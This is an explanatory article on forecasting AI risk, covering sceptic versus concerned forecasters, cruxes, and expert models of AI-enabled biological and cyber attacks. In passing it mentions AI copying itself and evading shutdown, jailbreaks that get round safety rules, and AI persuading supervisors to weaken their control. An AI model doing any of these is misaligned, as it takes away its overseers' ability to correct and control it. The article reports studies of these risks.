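Some readers thought the tournament gave participants too little chance to persuade one another. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that they couldn't absorb those arguments in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions. One participant said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

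The institute responded with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The researchers chose the two groups because their views on AI risk differed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament and had argued well. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the researchers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The researchers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because both groups were selected this way, the 25% and 20%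 below do not represent the views of AI experts in general.

The sceptics first read a series of essays on AI risk. Everyone then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

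The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
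| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so there is little sign that their views shifted. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. However, three of the six attributed this to the way governments and the public had begun to react to OpenAI's newly released GPT-4, rather than to anything a sceptic had said.

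Such stubbornness is common among scholars. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when participants in adversarial collaborations were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify. The 22 people arguing about the year 2100 had no results to look at, unlike some of those scholars, who had run studies together.

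The two sides seem to have understood one another. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, and the answers largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Concerned participants wrote that killing every human is very hard and that the case for AI risk rests on theory. Sceptics wrote that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as alignment, and that companies have reasons to be careless. It therefore looks wrong to explain the disagreement by saying that these nine superforecasters had never properly heard the case, although a person can summarise an argument well without appreciating how strong it is.

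### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the best, and about an hour each on four.

A good crux has to be informative and also reasonably likely to go either way. The researchers' example is Alice, who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if they don't, it will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty about an event with probability *p* can be written as

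*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is zero if she is certain and highest at 50%. If the crux has probability *c*, and her forecasts with and without it are *p*₁ and *p*₀, then the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove is

[*H*(*p*) − *c* × *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *c*) × *H*(*p*₀)] / *H*(*p*).

For Alice this comes to 2.1%, where 100% would mean learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The figure is low, but the concerned group's best questions scored about the same.

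The table gives median answers for some of the strongest cruxes. For comparison, the sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Sceptics' forecast if it happens | Concerned forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
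| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |

Of these events, each group found a change of mind among people like themselves the most informative. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group would cut its forecast by three-quarters, while the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably not just deferring to their peers, but assuming that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only for a good reason. Even so, evidence that persuades one group might not persuade the other.

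Several topics common in policy debates did not work as cruxes. The median person on either side would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether the US economy grows by 4% a year to 2030, whether the US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed, or whether AI becomes a partisan issue.

The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In one typical pair, a sceptic whom the researchers call Blake puts the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, Yael, puts it at 22.9%. If testers find those abilities, Yael's forecast rises to 30.5% and Blake's hardly changes, widening the gap to about 30 points. If testers don't find them, Yael's forecast falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecast gives the finding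 a 22% chance, so on average the gap narrows by about one point out of 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%.

The 5% is weak evidence that events before 2030 have little to do with the disagreement, though people have often used it that way. It measures the effect of only one question, and the researchers didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. The sceptics' low starting forecasts also mean that they can expect only a small change, even if some events would change their forecasts a lot. A person who now says 0.1% can't consistently believe that she has more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because that alone would make her average future forecast more than 0.1%.

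People's predictions of their own reactions are not very reliable either. One question was about two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these events would raise her forecast to 37%. When the researchers asked again and had participants think for about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's original forecast. Some presumably thought that visible disasters would force governments to act. Although the concerned group mostly said that particular policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, some lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

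### How fast the world changes

Both groups expected AI to become highly capable by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by then it will outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

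The sceptics expected a long, uneven transition in which robots would lag behind software, some important tasks would still need people, and firms and governments would adopt the technology slowly or choose not to. They put the chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used at 20.4%, while the concerned group put it at 4%.

The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

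| When at least one of these happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because medians don't have to sum to the overall figure. Either way, the sceptics thought AI had a substantial chance of going badly wrong, but they didn't expect it to happen soon.

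This is the study's best evidence for any explanation of the gap, because the disagreement shrinks so much when the deadline is extended. But some of the shrinkage comes from including milder harms. The sceptics gave a higher median probability than the concerned group, 4% versus 2%, that misuse of AI would make most people miserable by 2100. Forecasts for the year 3000 are also hard to interpret, so agreement about them may not mean much.

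Even very fast economic growth might not settle the disagreement. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The highest estimate among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group. If such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the risk, because AI would have to be very powerful, eight would lower it, because the growth would suggest that people had AI under control, and four wouldn't change it.

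### The burden of proof

Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics wanted strong evidence that humanity was about to die out, because it has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and asked why people would fare better alongside something smarter than themselves.

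One concerned participant said that sceptics list everything that has to go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas the concerned list everything that has to go right for it to survive. If a sceptic thinks that extinction takes five steps, each with a 25% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. If someone else thinks that survival takes five successes, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of disaster. The 0.1% and 23% figures are close to the two groups' actual medians, and none of the individual guesses behind them seems unreasonable.

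Both methods are valid if the list is right. The sceptic's calculation puts the risk too low if another route to extinction avoids one of her steps, and the other calculation puts it too high if humanity can miss one of the five successes and still survive. Debaters would therefore do better to list and check the routes than to exchange final probabilities.

However, this explanation of the gap rests on the researchers' reading of the forum posts, calls and written answers. Three sceptics did name the long chain of necessary steps as their main disagreement with the other side. But nobody tested whether starting from the opposite list changes a person's forecast, though the experiment would be fairly easy. People may also pick the list that suits a conclusion they have already reached.

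### Who ends up on each side

Specialists on AI's dangers will probably be more worried than equally knowledgeable people chosen at random, because worry draws people into the field. The tournament's experts gave higher extinction risks than superforecasters for nuclear and biological threats as well as for AI. Self-selection could explain this pattern, but so could specialists knowing more about how things go wrong.

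Selection seems unlikely to explain all of the experts' concern about AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome. This is higher than the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, although AI Impacts' question was broader and had no deadline. Selection may matter more for the concerned group's 25%, but the follow-up can't be used to test this because its organizers chose the participants.

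The superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. Because most things don't change much in a year or so, a habit of betting on slow change would have helped them. That habit may or may not suit forecasts for 2100.

Personality might also explain the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics took longer over each question and met more deadlines, and that early reviewers guessed the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. With only 11 people on each side, this is very weak evidence. The institute also wants to study whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others, which would be much more useful to know.

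The size of the disagreement also depends on whether the question is about extinction. A commenter on the institute's summary, who broadly shared the concerned group's views, thought the focus on extinction might be misleading because they considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% for the concerned and 1% for the sceptics. This 32-fold gap is still huge, but much smaller than the 250-fold gap at the start of the project. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of such a disaster called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

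### Why superforecasters gave the higher number in 2026

Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities of harm from AI than experts do, but in LEAP's ninth wave the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and the median expert 62%. The main reason is probably that the question asked about a milder harm than earlier ones did, though superforecasters may also have moved closer to the experts' view of AI since 2022.

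An event counts if it kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters tend to start from past frequencies, which gives a very low probability for human extinction but a high one for accidents that kill 50 people. The sceptics already showed this pattern in 2023, when they gave a slightly higher probability than the concerned group did to misuse that leaves most people miserable.

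There are also hints of a real change. In 2023 the sceptics gave a 0.25% chance that AI would cause two separate and escalating deadly events by 2030. Forecasts from LEAP's superforecasters now imply a chance of about 17% for a single major harm event by 2031. The figures aren't comparable, because one event is much more likely than two and LEAP's question also counts financial damage. Still, it would be surprising if none of the difference came from what AI has done since 2023. Superforecasters' ratings of AI's importance also rose more than experts' did between LEAP's first and eighth waves.

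LEAP repeated the tournament's question about the death of a tenth of humanity, but the Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights give only the experts' medians for 2100, which are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. When the tournament asked the question in 2022, without any assumption about progress, superforecasters gave almost exactly 2% and AI experts gave 12%. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, so their lower figures may reflect a different mix of people rather than less concern. The superforecasters' answers to LEAP's question would show much more clearly how far apart the two groups still are.

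## Surveys that estimate one route to harm step by step

In the debates between sceptics and concerned experts, some people reached their final probabilities by thinking through a chain of events, mostly in their heads. In a step-by-step estimate, researchers write the chain down and ask experts about each step. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers trace how an accident could unfold and estimate the chance of each step. For AI, researchers have mostly used it on cyberattacks and biological attacks, where people already know roughly what obstacles an attacker faces.

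### How the estimates combine

Suppose 20 criminal gangs each try to break into 50 companies a year. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Experts then estimate how AI would change each of these figures:

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 75 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times |
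| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $81 million | about 4 times |

Damage quadruples although no single figure even doubles. Someone who had to guess the total in one go could easily miss this.

Errors multiply too, so if all four figures in the "with AI" column are twice as high as they should be, the total is 16 times too high. Usually some errors cancel out. If the experts are 90% sure of each figure to within a factor of two, and their errors are independent, they can be 90% sure of the total to within roughly a factor of four, or between $20 million and $324 million. The bottom of that range is the damage the gangs do without AI, so the experts would still have to give about a 5% chance that AI makes things no worse. Real models use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each factor from the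 experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of totals.

The breakdown also shows where a safeguard would act. If better email filters brought the chance of success back down to 2%, the expected damage would fall from $81 million to $54 million. LEAP's forecasts of total cybercrime losses can't be used to estimate the effect of a particular safeguard in this way.

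### Epidemics and safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what language models (the systems behind chatbots) could do by early 2026, and under further assumptions about safeguards. The researchers varied the conditions around one event instead of multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps.

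| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus in a laboratory | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies keep their models proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safety rules. Major economies also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

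*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that safeguards would cut the experts' median estimate of the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Its abstract gives only the 0.3%, the 1.5% and the 0.4%, so a reader would naturally think the fall was from 1.5%, which belongs to a different scenario. By the experts' medians, the safeguards would still remove about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%, which matters to a regulator deciding whether to make screening compulsory.

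The median was higher in the scenario in which a model beats virologists on a test (1.5%) than in the scenario in which half of beginners succeed in the laboratory (1.25%). This is odd, because a model that does well on the test may or may not help a beginner in a laboratory. The experts may have read the test result as a sign that AI had become powerful in many other ways. The gap is also small enough to be noise.

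Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so as of April 2025. The experts would not necessarily raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% in response, because they might decide that a test AI passed five years early was easier than it looked, and that passing it is a weaker sign of danger.

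### A full chain for lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the risk of attacks by individuals or very small groups into a chain of six parameters. They cover who would be able and willing to attempt an attack, whether the authorities would stop them, whether an epidemic would follow and how many people would die. Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, estimated the parameters from past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

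He then assumed that AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and also helps with planning. Without new safeguards, these changes would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% ranges are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. This gives Righetti's figures some support, but the reviewers may have anchored on them when reading his report.

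He puts the difference AI makes at about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion, and argues that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The figure is an average over many possible years, in most of which nothing would happen. It works out to over $8 million per death, compared with $100,000 at the bottom of the Delphi study's catastrophic level, so the same number of deaths could equal $100 billion of harm by his measure and far less by the Delphi study's.

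### Testing one link

The advantage of a chain of steps is that researchers can sometimes test part of it. In 2025 a non-profit called Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet group (about five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (about four) completed all three core tasks.

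Before the results came in, Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict them:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |

The virologists did worst, though there were only 17 of them. This may be because they have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. A trial with nine successes can't rule out that AI helps a little, but it is good evidence against the 27%, which would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group.

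The trial tested nearly the same step that raises Righetti's estimate from 0.15% to 1.0%. The ten-point rise in laboratory skill that he used did not appear with the models of mid-2025, even though o3 had matched the virologists on the written test that spring. Models have improved since, and the forecasters expected success rates with AI to rise to 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and to 11% by 2030.

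The results barely changed the forecasters' view of the overall risk. They had put a 0.3% chance on a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who took part again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%. It makes sense that the risk would rise by less than novices' success rate, because most people who could do the work would never want to cause an epidemic.

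In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. Their answers were much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that information builds consensus, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, as in a Delphi study.

### From hacking puzzles to a criminal's chances

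In cyber models, too, the link between test scores and what attackers can do is weak. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, started with a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a criminal gang would be to create and deploy working malware once it had tricked its way into a large company. Professional forecasters had estimated the probability at 25% without AI.

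The cybersecurity experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench. The fastest human team took seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI could solve. They gave 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve every puzzle in the benchmark.

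Seven experts answered all the questions in the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misunderstood the task. The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. On the fourth puzzle, three people in one group gave final estimates between 55% and 60%, while two people in the other both said 33%. The first group thought that many gangs have little technical skill and would gain a lot from AI. The second thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

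Discussion within the groups may have widened the gap between them. One member of the first group initially estimated 40%, close to the second group's view, then raised her estimate to 55% after hearing her colleagues. She might have lowered it if she had been in the other group. Murray and colleagues consider the disagreement useful because it shows that more puzzles won't help much and that the field needs tests closer to real attacks.

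### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI extended the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the risk in each scenario by multiplying the same four factors as in the invented example: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. It breaks the chance of success into as many as 14 steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The figures for attacks without AI come from past incidents, industry data and expert review.

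The study uses benchmark scores as the pilot did and adds a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses flaws found in real software. For a ransomware attack on a small business, each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed answered twice, with a discussion in between.

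Human experts estimated only that scenario this way. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One real expert checked the answers for implausible values.

AI at the level of autumn 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised the risk further. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. AI helped attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, which gives defenders some idea of where to concentrate.

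In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk went down. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would slow or mislead skilled attackers. The researchers also found another reason: the language model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones it started from. Such ranges can lower the estimated risk because rare, expensive attacks can dominate an average. If nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $50 million, the average is $5.9 million, but an estimator who overlooks the tenth gets $1 million.

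Both human experts and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their success probabilities differed by only 6% on average. The language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and two gaps of that size, multiplied together, make a total 91% lower. The humans' estimate of AI's overall effect was in places more than ten times as large as the language model's. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, eight of the nine risk models probably show less risk than human experts would have estimated.

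The human experts could still be wrong. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline she was supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The nine also differed in how well they allowed for being wrong. Experts far from the group's average should usually be less certain, but the correlation between distance from the average and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine.

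The phishing result is perhaps the least reliable, because phishing depends on deceiving people and, as Murray and colleagues admit, neither benchmark tests that. It is also the largest increase in the study, and it comes from a simulated panel that extrapolated from tests of a different skill. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help people compare risks.

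### Linked steps and missing routes

Multiplying the probabilities of linked steps as if they were independent can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an attack has three steps. Half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying the three rates gives the attack a 12.5% chance of success. The correct figure is 36.5%, because a gang that gets through the first step is probably skilled and therefore likely to get through the other two.

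The remedy is to ask about each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones succeeded. In this example the answers would be 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to the correct total. SaferAI's researchers asked experts to assume only that the previous step had succeeded, and argue that this is equivalent because failure at any step ends the attack. That is true if experts understand that a gang at step three has passed both earlier steps. An expert who considered only step two would answer 82% again for step three, giving a total of about 34%. This error is small but could grow in a longer chain. The models should still capture much of the connection between steps, because each scenario specifies roughly how skilled the attackers are and every step depends on the same AI abilities.

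An estimate will be too high if it leaves out a step that attackers need, and too low if it leaves out another route to the same harm. The second error could also affect the sceptics' chains. Righetti's model, for example, excludes attacks by states, and SaferAI's nine scenarios don't add up to a figure for all cybercrime. A kind of attack that nobody attempts today is even harder to estimate, because its baseline is zero and any multiple of zero is still zero. Murray and colleagues concede that entirely new threats need a different method.

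Their models also assume that every attacker has full use of the AI system and that defenders don't respond. They defend the assumption of full access by replying that even the most advanced AI systems can still be jailbroken, and that a factor for access would be easy to add. In the invented example, if safeguards kept AI from three-quarters of the gangs, about a quarter of the extra $61 million would remain, for a total of $35 million. They leave out defenders' responses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That may be true for a year or two, but it seems a poor assumption for forecasts about AI much more capable than today's, because companies will have had time to react.

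Panels are small because few people understand both AI and cybersecurity, and a full set of estimates takes them weeks or months. Murray and colleagues don't think trials can replace expert estimates, because nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage and a trial can only test AI systems that already exist. They also argue that publishing uncertain numbers lets critics identify the exact figure they dispute, though this gives no reason to trust the totals yet.

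### Newer models and simulated experts

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses applying SaferAI's method to biological risk, where there is less data. A biological panel has to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened, whereas cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports. The paper therefore recommends training participants in calibration and drawing on several kinds of expertise, since someone who can interpret a biology benchmark may know little about how attackers behave.

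*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) considers the risk that an AI system talks people into decisions that weaken their control over it. It splits this risk into how often the danger arises, how likely harm is each time and how bad the harm would be. The paper suggests asking experts to estimate quantities that are hard to measure, such as the frequency and the severity, alongside direct tests of AI systems. It also notes that an attempt at persuasion could lower the chance of harm, because a bad argument may put a human supervisor on guard. A model in which each factor can only rise with AI's abilities would leave out this effect.

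The shortage of experts has increased interest in simulating them with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies language models as substitutes for expert panels, cites earlier work in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records doubts about this substitution but also strong interest in testing it, because human panels are expensive and hard to fill. Some participants also doubted that superforecasters could replace experts, since it is unclear whether general forecasting skill helps in judging how much an AI system contributes to one technical step of an attack.

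The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence about AI systems escaping human control altogether. A panel can't estimate the probability of each step until someone has identified the steps.

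## How wording, incentives and averaging change the answer

For comparison with its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. The institute then asked people from the same sample the question in a different way, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

The second time, participants saw about ten events with known probabilities before answering, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in X in the phrase "1 in X". Karger, who worked on the survey, describes these changes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

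| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. Bouchard, who criticised the wording of LEAP's scenario question, cited the 750,000-fold change as further evidence that wording matters.

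### Percentages, odds and examples

The institute changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from the "1 in X" format and how much from the examples. Either could have contributed. People mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where several outcomes are realistic, and odds of one in millions used for lotteries. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" might therefore write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. Separating the two effects would take four groups, one for each combination of format and examples.

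The lower number isn't necessarily the better one. When the institute later removed the lowest examples from the list, several participants picked the lowest number that remained. Karger says they could be badly calibrated, or could have meant only that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers were closer to ratings than to probabilities.

Examples can improve an estimate when the right answer can be checked. Karger's interviewer guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure, which Karger put at about 1 in 50,000. But for AI-caused extinction, nobody can check whether the examples improved people's judgement or just gave them new numbers to copy.

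People with relevant jobs may have the same trouble with small probabilities. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and suggested about 15%.

When Karger gave the interview, the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less than it affected the public, since most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The tournament gives this some support, because experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. They could clearly use very small numbers when they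 had a historical frequency to start from. It is harder to say whether they can do so without one, as they had to for AI.

Asking about a rare disaster may raise people's estimates of its probability. Karger and colleagues note that people give too much weight to near-zero probabilities when a question draws attention to them, and often ignore them otherwise. People also tend to give a broad event a lower probability than the sum of their estimates for its parts. For example, they may think war somewhere in the world is less likely than their estimates for each region add up to. This could matter for the Delphi study, which divided AI risk into 24 categories. An expert who would have given 15% to catastrophic harm from AI as a whole could give several percentage points to each of a dozen categories, for a total above 15%. Nobody on that panel gave an overall figure, so this can't be checked.

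Researchers can at least test which formats work best on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher who works with the institute, was leading such an experiment. Among the first few hundred participants, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not last. He hopes to move gradually to harder questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. This seems like the right approach, although questions about AI will still be very different from questions about lightning.

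Format also affects how people read the results. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for probabilities below 1%, because small percentages need decimals. It also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 since 700 is the larger number. Using a common denominator avoids this. For example, the public's two median answers on AI would be 600,000 in 30 million and 1 in 30 million.

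### Smaller changes in wording

AI Impacts' variants had much smaller effects. In 2023 the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome varied by 13 percentage points between versions of its question. But every version asked for a percentage, so these results don't show that researchers' answers would stay about the same in a different format.

AI Impacts has used two formats to ask when AI will reach some ability. In the fixed-year format, respondents estimate the probability by a given year, such as the chance that machines will beat humans at every task by 2045. In the fixed-probability format, they estimate the year when the probability will reach a given level, such as 50%. A perfectly consistent respondent who says the chance will reach 50% in 2045 must also give 50% as the chance by 2045.

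Respondents may answer the two formats inconsistently because each gives them different hints. The years in a fixed-year question suggest which dates the researchers consider plausible. A fixed-probability question that asks when the chance of an event will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will, but someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the event will never happen has no year to give.

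LEAP uses the fixed-probability format when it asks panellists for low, middle and high values. There is some evidence that this format distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones more reliably. Karger and colleagues favour it for extreme risks because forecasters can choose their own cut-offs. For example, a forecaster could give a number of deaths from some cause that she thinks has only a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. The format works for death tolls, but extinction either happens or doesn't, so forecasters still have to give a single small probability for it.

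### The Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He and the moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the talk. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys. Before the talk, the audience's mean answer to the extinction question was about three times the mean among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023.

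*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives several reasons why the two figures aren't comparable. The audience was self-selected, and the surveys were more than two years apart. The Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which may have raised their answers. Finally, the researchers could type any number, while the audience chose from seven bands.

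The bands alone could have changed the mean. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, and the lowest two bands were "under 5%" and "5–20%". An estimate of 5%, the median in 2023, would have counted as 12.5%, and an estimate of 1 in 30 million would have counted as 2.5%. The middle option was 40–60%, "roughly a coin flip", and people who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale.

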